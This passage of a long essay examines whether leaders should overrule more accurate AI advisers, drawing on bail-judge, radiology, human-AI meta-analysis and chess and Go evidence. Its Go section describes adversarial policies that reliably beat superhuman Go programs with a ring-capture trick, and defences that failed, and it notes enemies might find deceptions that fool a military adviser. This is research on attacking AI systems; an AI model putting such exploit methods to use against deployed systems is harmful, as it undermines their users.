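*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a limit on combining the judgments of two calibrated parties. A party is calibrated if the things it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For any fixed rule that turns the two parties' stated probabilities into a yes or a no, there is some possible situation in which the rule does worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This applies even to the natural rule of following whoever is more confident.

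The method of their proof yields a small example. Suppose that a leader and his adviser each estimate the chance of an enemy attack on 219 occasions:

| Adviser's estimate | Leader's estimate | Does the attack come? | Occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | No | 7 |
| 90% | 100% | Yes | 63 |
| 100% | 30% | Yes | 3 |
| 30% | 90% | No | 14 |
| 100% | 90% | Yes | 126 |
| 30% | 100% | Yes | 6 |

The adviser and the leader are both calibrated. For instance, the adviser puts the chance of an attack at 90 percent on 70 occasions, and the attack comes on 63 of them. Always following the adviser produces 13 errors, and always following the leader produces 17. Following whichever is more confident produces 21, as does averaging their estimates. The adviser's 90 percent is accurate across the 70 occasions as a whole, but the leader has doubts on exactly the 7 when no attack comes.

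In this example, a leader could do better by siding with the less confident party whenever neither is certain, but that rule would fail in another situation. To know which rule to use, the leader needs a record of who was right in past disagreements, or assurance that the two parties' errors are independent. Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone can generally guarantee such independence between a person and an algorithm.

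The theorem allows one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, so a leader could defer to the adviser except when he is certain it has blundered. That would work if leaders were never wrong when they felt certain, but people who feel certain are often wrong.

The theorem shows that every such rule can fail, but not how often. It also applies only to verdicts scored as right or wrong. If the two parties instead estimate a probability and are scored by squared error, the average of their estimates never does worse than the less accurate of the two.

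It also covers only a single exchange of views. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a person and a model take turns stating an estimate and revising it. If each side's estimates are right on average given what the other has just said, the two come close to agreement on most questions, and their final estimates are more accurate than either side's first ones. This process resembles Cohen's unequal dialogue, except that nobody has the final word. But the condition on each side's estimates is demanding. A leader would normally need many past cases with known outcomes to learn how far to move when the adviser disagrees, and few leaders fight enough wars to have them.

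### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose an attack seems as likely as not until an intercepted message raises the odds to three to one, or 75 percent. The adviser and the leader both read the message and reach that estimate. If the leader then counts the adviser's estimate as separate evidence, he triples the odds again, to nine to one, and becomes 90 percent sure, even though both estimates rest on the same message.

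The same mistake can make a leader too stubborn when he disagrees. He may doubt that an attack is coming because he has read a report that the enemy is short of fuel. If the adviser has read that report along with a hundred others and still expects the attack, it has already lowered its estimate of the chance of attack to account for the shortage. A leader who lowers that estimate further because of the shortage is counting it twice.

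Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who gives each opinion the weight its accuracy deserves but ignores the overlap. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. When it is above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse than they would be with no AI at all. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than the person does with its help. In the settings they use for illustration, this happens once the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the person if the overlap is 45 percent, and only 1.1 times if it is 67 percent. (Precision here is the inverse of the variance of the errors.)

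Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone, so in this model all the harm comes from double counting. The model is simple, and the person in it never learns from experience. But there is some evidence that people misread agreement. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), used-car buyers found it reassuring when the parts of an AI's advice agreed, although the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the parts agreed. The buyers never learned how their decisions turned out, so they had no chance to discover this.

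Much depends on whether the leader has evidence the adviser lacks. If the adviser already has all the leader's evidence and uses it well, the leader's opinion adds no information, and in this model giving it any weight makes the estimate worse.

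## What happens when people overrule more accurate predictions?

Overruling a better adviser improves decisions only if the leader picks the right cases. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether people can do this. Most of the evidence suggests they usually can't, although almost none of it comes from war.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, who devised the broken-leg example, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of predicting how a person will behave or how an illness will develop. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of a case in his head. In statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a fixed formula combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in every one the formula was at least as accurate as the expert, even though many formulas were crude.

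Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the subject again in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), when nearly 100 such studies had produced much the same result. Most of them compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and can reject it. One study in the review tested this on the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction. The formula was right in 83 percent of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58 percent without it and in 75 percent after seeing its answers, so it helped them, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

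The largest of the older reviews, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts clearly won in 6 to 16 percent. The two were about equal in the rest. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the person being assessed.

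Formulas have an advantage over people because they treat the same facts the same way every time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which a model trained only to imitate judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model applied the judges' general habits consistently, without their lapses.

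### Judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough study of overrides in real decisions. American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the large mid-Atlantic city studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores every defendant from 1 to 6 on each risk, using facts such as age and past convictions. It recommends detention for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of the total.

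Judges see the scores and the recommendation, and may ignore them for any reason. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of these cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

A defendant in jail has almost no opportunity for misconduct, so nobody can directly count how many of these overrides were mistakes. Angelova and colleagues instead relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so that different judges saw similar defendants. The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80 percent of defendants. Some judges released nearly all of that group, and others detained more of it. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate within the group against the share of it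 he released, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who released everyone in the group. They estimated that 13.8 percent of the whole group would have committed misconduct if released.

They repeated the exercise with stricter and looser cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have performed if it had released as many people as each judge did. Equal release rates matter because a judge may agree with the algorithm's ranking of defendants but override it because he thinks the city jails too many people. In that case, the misconduct rate among the defendants he releases will match the algorithm's. It will be higher only if he is worse at picking whom to release.

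Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They estimate that 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. At equal release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15 percent. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, this means that the defendants the judges jailed would have been less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

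The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. This doesn't seem to have been luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. But the judges who beat it were hard to recognise, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and had similar politics and years of experience. The only background that predicted performance was a career in law enforcement, and former police officers tended to do worse.

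Better and weaker judges also treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way, but they differed in how they handled facts it lacked. Compared with better judges, weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts risk well. They were more lenient towards defendants whom court staff had flagged for aggravating factors, usually a threat to other people, although these flags predict risk better. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on race, while the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and money.

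Weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Different goals, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates, don't seem to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, which was a simple points system. The share rose to 95 percent when the researchers compared the judges with a more accurate machine-learning model, so some judges who improved on the points system did not improve on the better model.

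A randomised trial with judges had a different result. The judges saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time when they saw them, but made about as many errors as they did without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the trial, also finds that replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. The judges had good reason to override the algorithm because it wasn't the better predictor. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they show that an algorithm doesn't always predict better than the person it advises.

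### When the AI is the stronger partner

The bail evidence covers one kind of decision in one country's courts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 percent of the systems tested, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

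Vaccaro and colleagues put the experiments' 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

That average conceals a reversal. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), although it still did better than people alone. One research team had run the same experiment on different tasks, and it shows the pattern clearly:

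| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person who always accepted the AI's answers about hotel reviews would have scored 73 percent, so the four-point loss must have come from overrides, and more of them must have been wrong than right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the bird images well. The AI was less accurate there than the people using it, but it still raised their score by nine points because they could tell which of its answers to accept.

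The −0.54 is the more relevant number for a leader with a superhuman adviser, but the experiments varied widely, so it doesn't predict how much any particular leader would lose. The usual remedies, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference to whether the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone.

Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but not when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, which could be chance). Drawing up a campaign plan is closer to open-ended creation, but this result doesn't show that substitution is better than a veto. People who create something with an AI usually build on its work, whereas a leader who substitutes his own plan discards the adviser's.

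### What radiologists did with a better adviser

Leaders often justify an override by saying they know things the adviser doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such knowledge helps. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to judge whether chest X-rays showed certain abnormalities. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probability for each abnormality, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had seen only the X-rays. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five highly experienced specialists.

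The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' estimates by about 4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that combining a radiologist's estimate with the AI's in the ideal way would have been more accurate than using either alone.

The radiologists didn't come close to this. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It made them less accurate when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had already been confident, generally rightly, that nothing was wrong.

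Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight leads people to override it too much. Treating its opinion as independent can also make them follow weak advice too far, so telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would not have fully solved the problem.

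Lack of preparation was probably not the reason. The radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy, studied fifty examples of its output and passed a comprehension test before they started. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, hospitals should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. A government could similarly decide in advance which military questions to leave to the adviser, but that would be hard to reconcile with the unequal dialogue, in which the statesman may question anything.

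### Newer models

The radiology experiment used a simple AI from 2019, and most systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were simple too. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the meta-analysis's figures describe older experiments and may not apply to work with current systems.

The pattern has so far persisted with generative AI, which includes chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their review for this technology, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's score alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Without the most unusual experiments,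 the loss shrinks to −0.20.

The new review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models it covers were probably out of date when it was published. The review team checked only small samples of the agents' work, but an agent built on a different company's model re-examined the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. The physicians with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians were left to use the model as they chose, so some may never have obtained its best answer. The trial is therefore weaker evidence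 about overruling than the bail and radiology studies, where everyone saw the prediction.

In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when they didn't divide the work. A leader who sets the aims and leaves the planning to the adviser would divide the work similarly. But Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

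### Do the results carry over to war?

Angelova and colleagues could measure the judges' mistakes because bail has unusually simple aims. They note that the same method would be hard to apply even to sentencing, where judges may pursue several goals at once. It would be much harder to apply to war. If a president rejects a plan because it would kill too many civilians, a researcher who counts only captured territory will record the override as a mistake, even though the president made the choice he wanted. The bail study could separate a judge's values from his predictions by comparing him with the algorithm at the same release rate, but no single number allows that comparison in war.

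This is a good reason not to apply the 2.4-point figure, or any other, to presidents, but a weaker reason to think they would override well. That is because a leader can settle a disagreement about aims by correcting the adviser's instructions, and many wartime disagreements, like Kennedy's with LeMay, are largely about predictions.

Wars are also too rare for anyone to have records of thousands of similar cases, as the bail algorithm's designers did. An adviser might therefore be much less reliable in war than its success elsewhere suggests. This means the adviser may not be superhuman, and the randomised bail trial shows how much that matters. But the rarity of wars doesn't show that overruling an adviser that really is better would do less harm in war than in court.

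Rarity hurts the leader's judgment too, and perhaps more. People learn when to trust themselves by finding out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, finds tentative signs that people and AI do better together when the people learn how their decisions turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people had this feedback and worse results when they didn't. A war leader gets very little feedback, gets it late, and seldom learns what would have happened under the plan he rejected.

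The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had enough practice with feedback. War rarely meets either condition, even for generals, which is part of Cohen's case for questioning them. An AI adviser might have less of this problem, since it could practise on simulated wars, but only if the simulations resembled real ones.

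A more serious difference is that an enemy would study a military adviser and might find a deception that reliably fools it, whereas defendants don't study the bail algorithm to defeat it. A leader who noticed the deception working would be right to overrule the adviser, however good its record against earlier enemies. Overruling it might also help by making decisions less predictable, but the adviser can do this too, by choosing at random among plans that are about equally good. Enemies also study leaders, and a leader who tends to overreact to shocking news, as the weaker judges did, is easy to manipulate.

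The experiments also leave out most of what Cohen's statesmen did. Bail hearings in the city usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges had generally already decided from a written report. They couldn't ask the algorithm what it had assumed, whereas Lincoln and Churchill could argue with their generals for months. The bail and radiology studies are therefore evidence about the override at the end of an argument, but not much evidence about the value of the argument. The generative systems in *AutoAnalysis* can often answer questions, and combinations still did worse than the better partner, though few people in an experiment question an adviser as persistently as Churchill did.

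Cohen's great statesmen might be like the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm. Some leaders probably do have that skill. But Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge and still could not reliably say how good each judge was. A leader makes only a handful of comparable decisions in a war, so neither he nor the voters could tell from his record whether he belonged to the 10 percent. His confidence wouldn't settle it either, because the weaker judges overrode the algorithm about as readily as the better ones.

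## What do chess and Go show about judging a superhuman player's advice?

Chess and Go players get the feedback that war leaders lack. They make thousands of comparable decisions, usually learn the result within hours, and can then use a stronger program to find their mistakes. Computers have been better than the best people at both games for years. War is a much messier test of skill, but the games show what happens to human objections as a machine adviser improves.

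### When amateurs beat supercomputers

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if people and machines played as partners. He tried it in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a chess program and a database of past games (History of Information, *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*). The match ended 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of the format. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. Six games are too few to prove much, but the programs probably saved Topalov from the tactical mistakes that Kasparov usually punished.

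In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two Hydra supercomputers, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two American amateurs using computers, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. Their chess ratings were 1685 and about 1400, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster who also had computers and a strong human partner. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, which he denied, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

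Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and several chess engines. For each move they usually picked three candidates or fewer, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They split the candidates between them to analyse, and when one man found a promising line, they compared the engines' evaluations of it. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position, and they knew about the horizon effect, in which an engine misses a danger just beyond the last move it calculates.

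Kasparov thought this method had won the two men the tournament. In a passage that The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes, he describes them as "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He credited "Weak human + machine + better process" with beating both the supercomputers and the grandmasters.

The amateurs sometimes overrode their engines. In the game that put them ahead in the final, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move on move 23. They moved their queen instead, because they thought this would force the opponent's queen onto a worse square. They then played the engines' pawn move on the next turn, so it's hard to say whether the override helped. They contributed mostly by deciding which engine to believe and which lines deserved more computing time. Like Clemenceau with Foch and Pétain, they had fallible advisers who disagreed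 and had known weaknesses.

Two years later, a machine without a human partner was already more competitive. It came first among 112 participants in a freestyle qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But it finished sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a married couple of strong players won the final with computer help.

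### What the human adds now

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. If people could still improve much on their engines' choices, the better players should regularly win.

Strong correspondence chess players now hardly ever beat each other. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, with one of the wins coming from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. 200 Open Games (2023), a chess blog, says that one opponent gave Edwards a knight for nothing, and counts only one result in the final as a win "over the board". Edwards adds that strong tournaments now regularly end without a win.

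Other correspondence chess players also report that wins have become rare. On a computer chess forum, braindied, in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, reports winning about a quarter of more than 500 games over the years, but only two since 2017, one of them through a clerical error. (NNUE is a type of neural network that engines use to evaluate positions.) Kaan, in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, says that all games at the top level are drawn unless somebody enters a wrong move.

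The draws show that people can rarely turn any improvement on an engine's moves into a win. That doesn't quite prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well enough, so once engines defend almost perfectly, a person could find slightly better moves than the engine's and still only draw.

Edwards gives examples of what a strong human could once contribute. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move he had prepared before the game. An engine searching only a few moves ahead would have evaluated the move as losing a piece. The advantage appeared several moves later, and Edwards used a computer to confirm it.

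In the world championship final, Edwards tried to coax an opponent into pushing one pawn down the board, which would have let him break through on the other side. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn halfway there. He thought he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He chose another plan and drew anyway. He thinks this kind of slow manoeuvring may be the main hope left for people. Another forum contributor, Berger, says in *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?* that players still occasionally find an opening that engines misjudge, usually with another engine's help.

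A few people probably still contribute something, but they are among the best in the world at working with engines, have days for each decision, and can test an idea before they rely on it. They also seem to avoid the loss that weaker human partners caused in other experiments, because they seldom override their engines.

### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which sent Lee out of the room, looked like a blunder to many experts. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that players normally use that kind of move to press an opponent's stones towards the edge, but AlphaGo played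 it so far from the edge that it seemed to hand Lee territory. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

The stone turned out to connect distant parts of the board and support several weak groups, and AlphaGo won the game. A professional with a veto might well have cancelled the move. That one veto might have done little harm, because AlphaGo was the stronger player and would have played its second choice. Routinely vetoing strange moves would do far more harm, because many of the moves where the machine is better than an expert look strange to him.

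In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered Lee's 78th move badly. The move surprised everyone, and Google also put the chance of a human playing that one at 1 in 10,000. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70 percent on move 79. The estimate collapsed only on move 87, and AlphaGo later resigned. According to Go Magic, stronger programs have since shown that Lee's move should not have worked, because AlphaGo would have kept a comfortable lead with the right reply.

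A human supervisor would have struggled to prevent this loss, because he would have had to reject AlphaGo's move 79 when the program's own estimate showed no sign of trouble. He also could not have relied on his own sense of who was winning. In the first game, commentators thought Lee was comfortable, but according to later computer analysis, AlphaGo had been ahead from very early on.

His one possible clue was that the opponent had just made an extremely unusual move. That might be a better reason to question a program than an unusual recommendation, because a program is more likely to go wrong in situations unlike those it has practised. One game can't establish this. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the loss that it was hard to say when and where "holes in its knowledge" would appear, according to beSUCCESS.

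### Why a strong move can look bad

Nobody can calculate a whole game of chess or Go. A player looks some way ahead and then judges the resulting position by rules of thumb, such as keeping the king safe or not giving up a queen for lesser pieces. These rules usually work, but they have exceptions. A stronger player calculates further or recognises more of the exceptions. When a stronger player's move breaks a rule, a weaker player can't tell from that alone whether the move is a sound exception or a blunder.

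The drawbacks of a strong move also tend to appear before its benefits. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In one position where most players would have kept attacking the enemy king, AlphaZero pulled its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieved the pressure on the king and gave the opponent time to prepare, but it was the only plan that kept AlphaZero's advantage.

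In another position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This drew the pawn forward one square, which left the opponent's king slightly exposed. AlphaZero planned to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight three moves later. The sacrifice gave AlphaZero the better position, but would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. Someone who looked only a few moves ahead would have noticed the seemingly wasted move and the lost queen, but not the reason for either.

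A leader could face the same problem with a plan that gives up a town this week for an advantage next month. If he can't follow the plan far enough to see the advantage, he can judge it only by the loss of the town.

### Can people learn to follow stronger play?

Professional Go players got better after AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose markedly after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game.

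The Go players did more than memorise the machine's moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did moves after the 20th, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the machine's recommendations, where memorised sequences would not have helped.

A natural experiment is evidence that the new AI programs, rather than something else, improved Go play around 2017. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of such research, reports that Korean players who had no access to the programs while in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones. An earlier analysis of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that people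 improve when they can observe the AI's reasoning.

This is encouraging for Cohen's kind of leader, but becoming a better player is much easier than becoming able to judge the machine's advice. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has had a Go rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. On the usual rating formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 1,600. Professionals who have improved still often disagree with the machine, and when they do, the machine is usually right.

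Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas directly. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only the patterns that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which ruled out 97.6 percent, and then dropped those that human games could explain equally well. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

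All four grandmasters improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from none out of twelve to five, while the one with the best starting score barely improved. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They had only four participants, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the lesson may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for odd moves. Even after the lesson, four of the best players alive missed the machine's move more than half the time, though the ideas had been chosen because they were teachable. A head of government would start with much less skill and have less time to study.

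### How people beat superhuman Go programs

So far the games suggest that a person who disagrees with a superhuman player should usually give way. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a serious exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo stronger than any human.

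The attacker was bad enough at Go to lose to amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until too late. Giving KataGo more time to calculate helped only partly, since the attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

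Wang and colleagues could run their own copy of KataGo and see its reply to any position. An enemy might not have that access to a military adviser. But the same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never practised against, so an enemy might be able to prepare on a similar system.

KataGo had played vast numbers of games against itself without learning to avoid the trap. A program can be far better than people on average and still fail nearly every time in some rare situation. Suppose an adviser goes wrong in only one kind of position in a thousand. If positions came up at random, its user could almost ignore the flaw, but an opponent who discovers it can steer every game toward that kind of position.

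Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training. The strengthened program stopped losing to the original attacker, but retrained attackers beat it with variations of the same trick. One attacker also discovered an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The developer added examples of the new attacks, and yet another attacker won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024.
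- The researchers put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat every attacker it had met, but a new one, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computing, won 81 percent of games against it at a superhuman setting.
- They built a professional-level program around a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. It fell for the ring trick too.

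The first two defences helped somewhat, because new attackers generally found it harder to win when the program had more time to calculate. None of the three removed the weakness, even though people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid it.

A human supervisor who knew the trick could therefore have saved KataGo by stepping in once the ring was in danger. But the same supervisor might also have vetoed move 37, so the reason for an objection matters. Experts doubted move 37 because it broke a general rule about where such moves belong. Someone who sees the ring in danger can point to particular stones and show, move by move, how the opponent will capture them. A specific objection like this deserves much more weight because another person or program can test it. Still, people had not noticed the flaw until a program trained to attack KataGo exposed it.

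### Advice that people can check

A person can sometimes safely follow superhuman advice without judging it. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with up to seven pieces on the board. In such a position, a player can rely on the computer's move even if it makes no sense to him.

Mathematicians have a more powerful version of this. Someone can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly simple program then checks that every step follows from the ones before. The reader doesn't need to understand the argument, only to make sure that the statement proved is the intended one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow and another about random networks, both solved by AI systems in 2026, along with their formal proofs. An expert who rejected such a proof because it looked strange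 would be mistaken.

No program can check a war plan this way, because the plan depends on what the enemy will do. Staff can still check parts of it, such as whether the fuel will last or whether two convoys need the same road at the same hour. A leader who asks the adviser to present these parts separately can save his judgment for the rest.

Chandra and colleagues also tested AI on advice that experts can check only with effort. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without human hints. Without internet access, it got 46 right and wrongly declared two problems impossible.

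At first the researchers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. They went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, and in every case found a subtle error in the physicist's own solution, even though the problem was in his specialty. The corrected solutions showed that Astra had been right. Its one remaining failure was an unusual puzzle that no system solved, in which the intended answer depended partly on a play on words.

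When a weaker system disagreed with an expert, the system was more likely to be wrong. GLM 5.3, the weakest system tested, got only 21 of the 50 problems right, and an expert would easily have spotted some of the mistakes that it and other systems made. In one four-dimensional problem, for example, two of the systems used formulas that are valid only in five dimensions. An expert who overruled GLM whenever it contradicted him would usually have been right, but doing the same with Astra would have replaced several right answers with wrong ones. The researchers avoided this by reworking the calculation, including the expert's part of it, whenever the two disagreed.

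## How could anyone know that an AI adviser is better at war?

It makes sense to defer to a superhuman adviser only if there is good evidence that it is superhuman. When Astra disagreed with a physicist, the researchers could rework the calculation to find out who was right, and in chess they can count the wins. Neither method works for war, because nobody can fight the same war twice, once on the adviser's plan and once on the general's. So far the evidence comes from tests of parts of the adviser's job.

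### What the Air Force experiments measured

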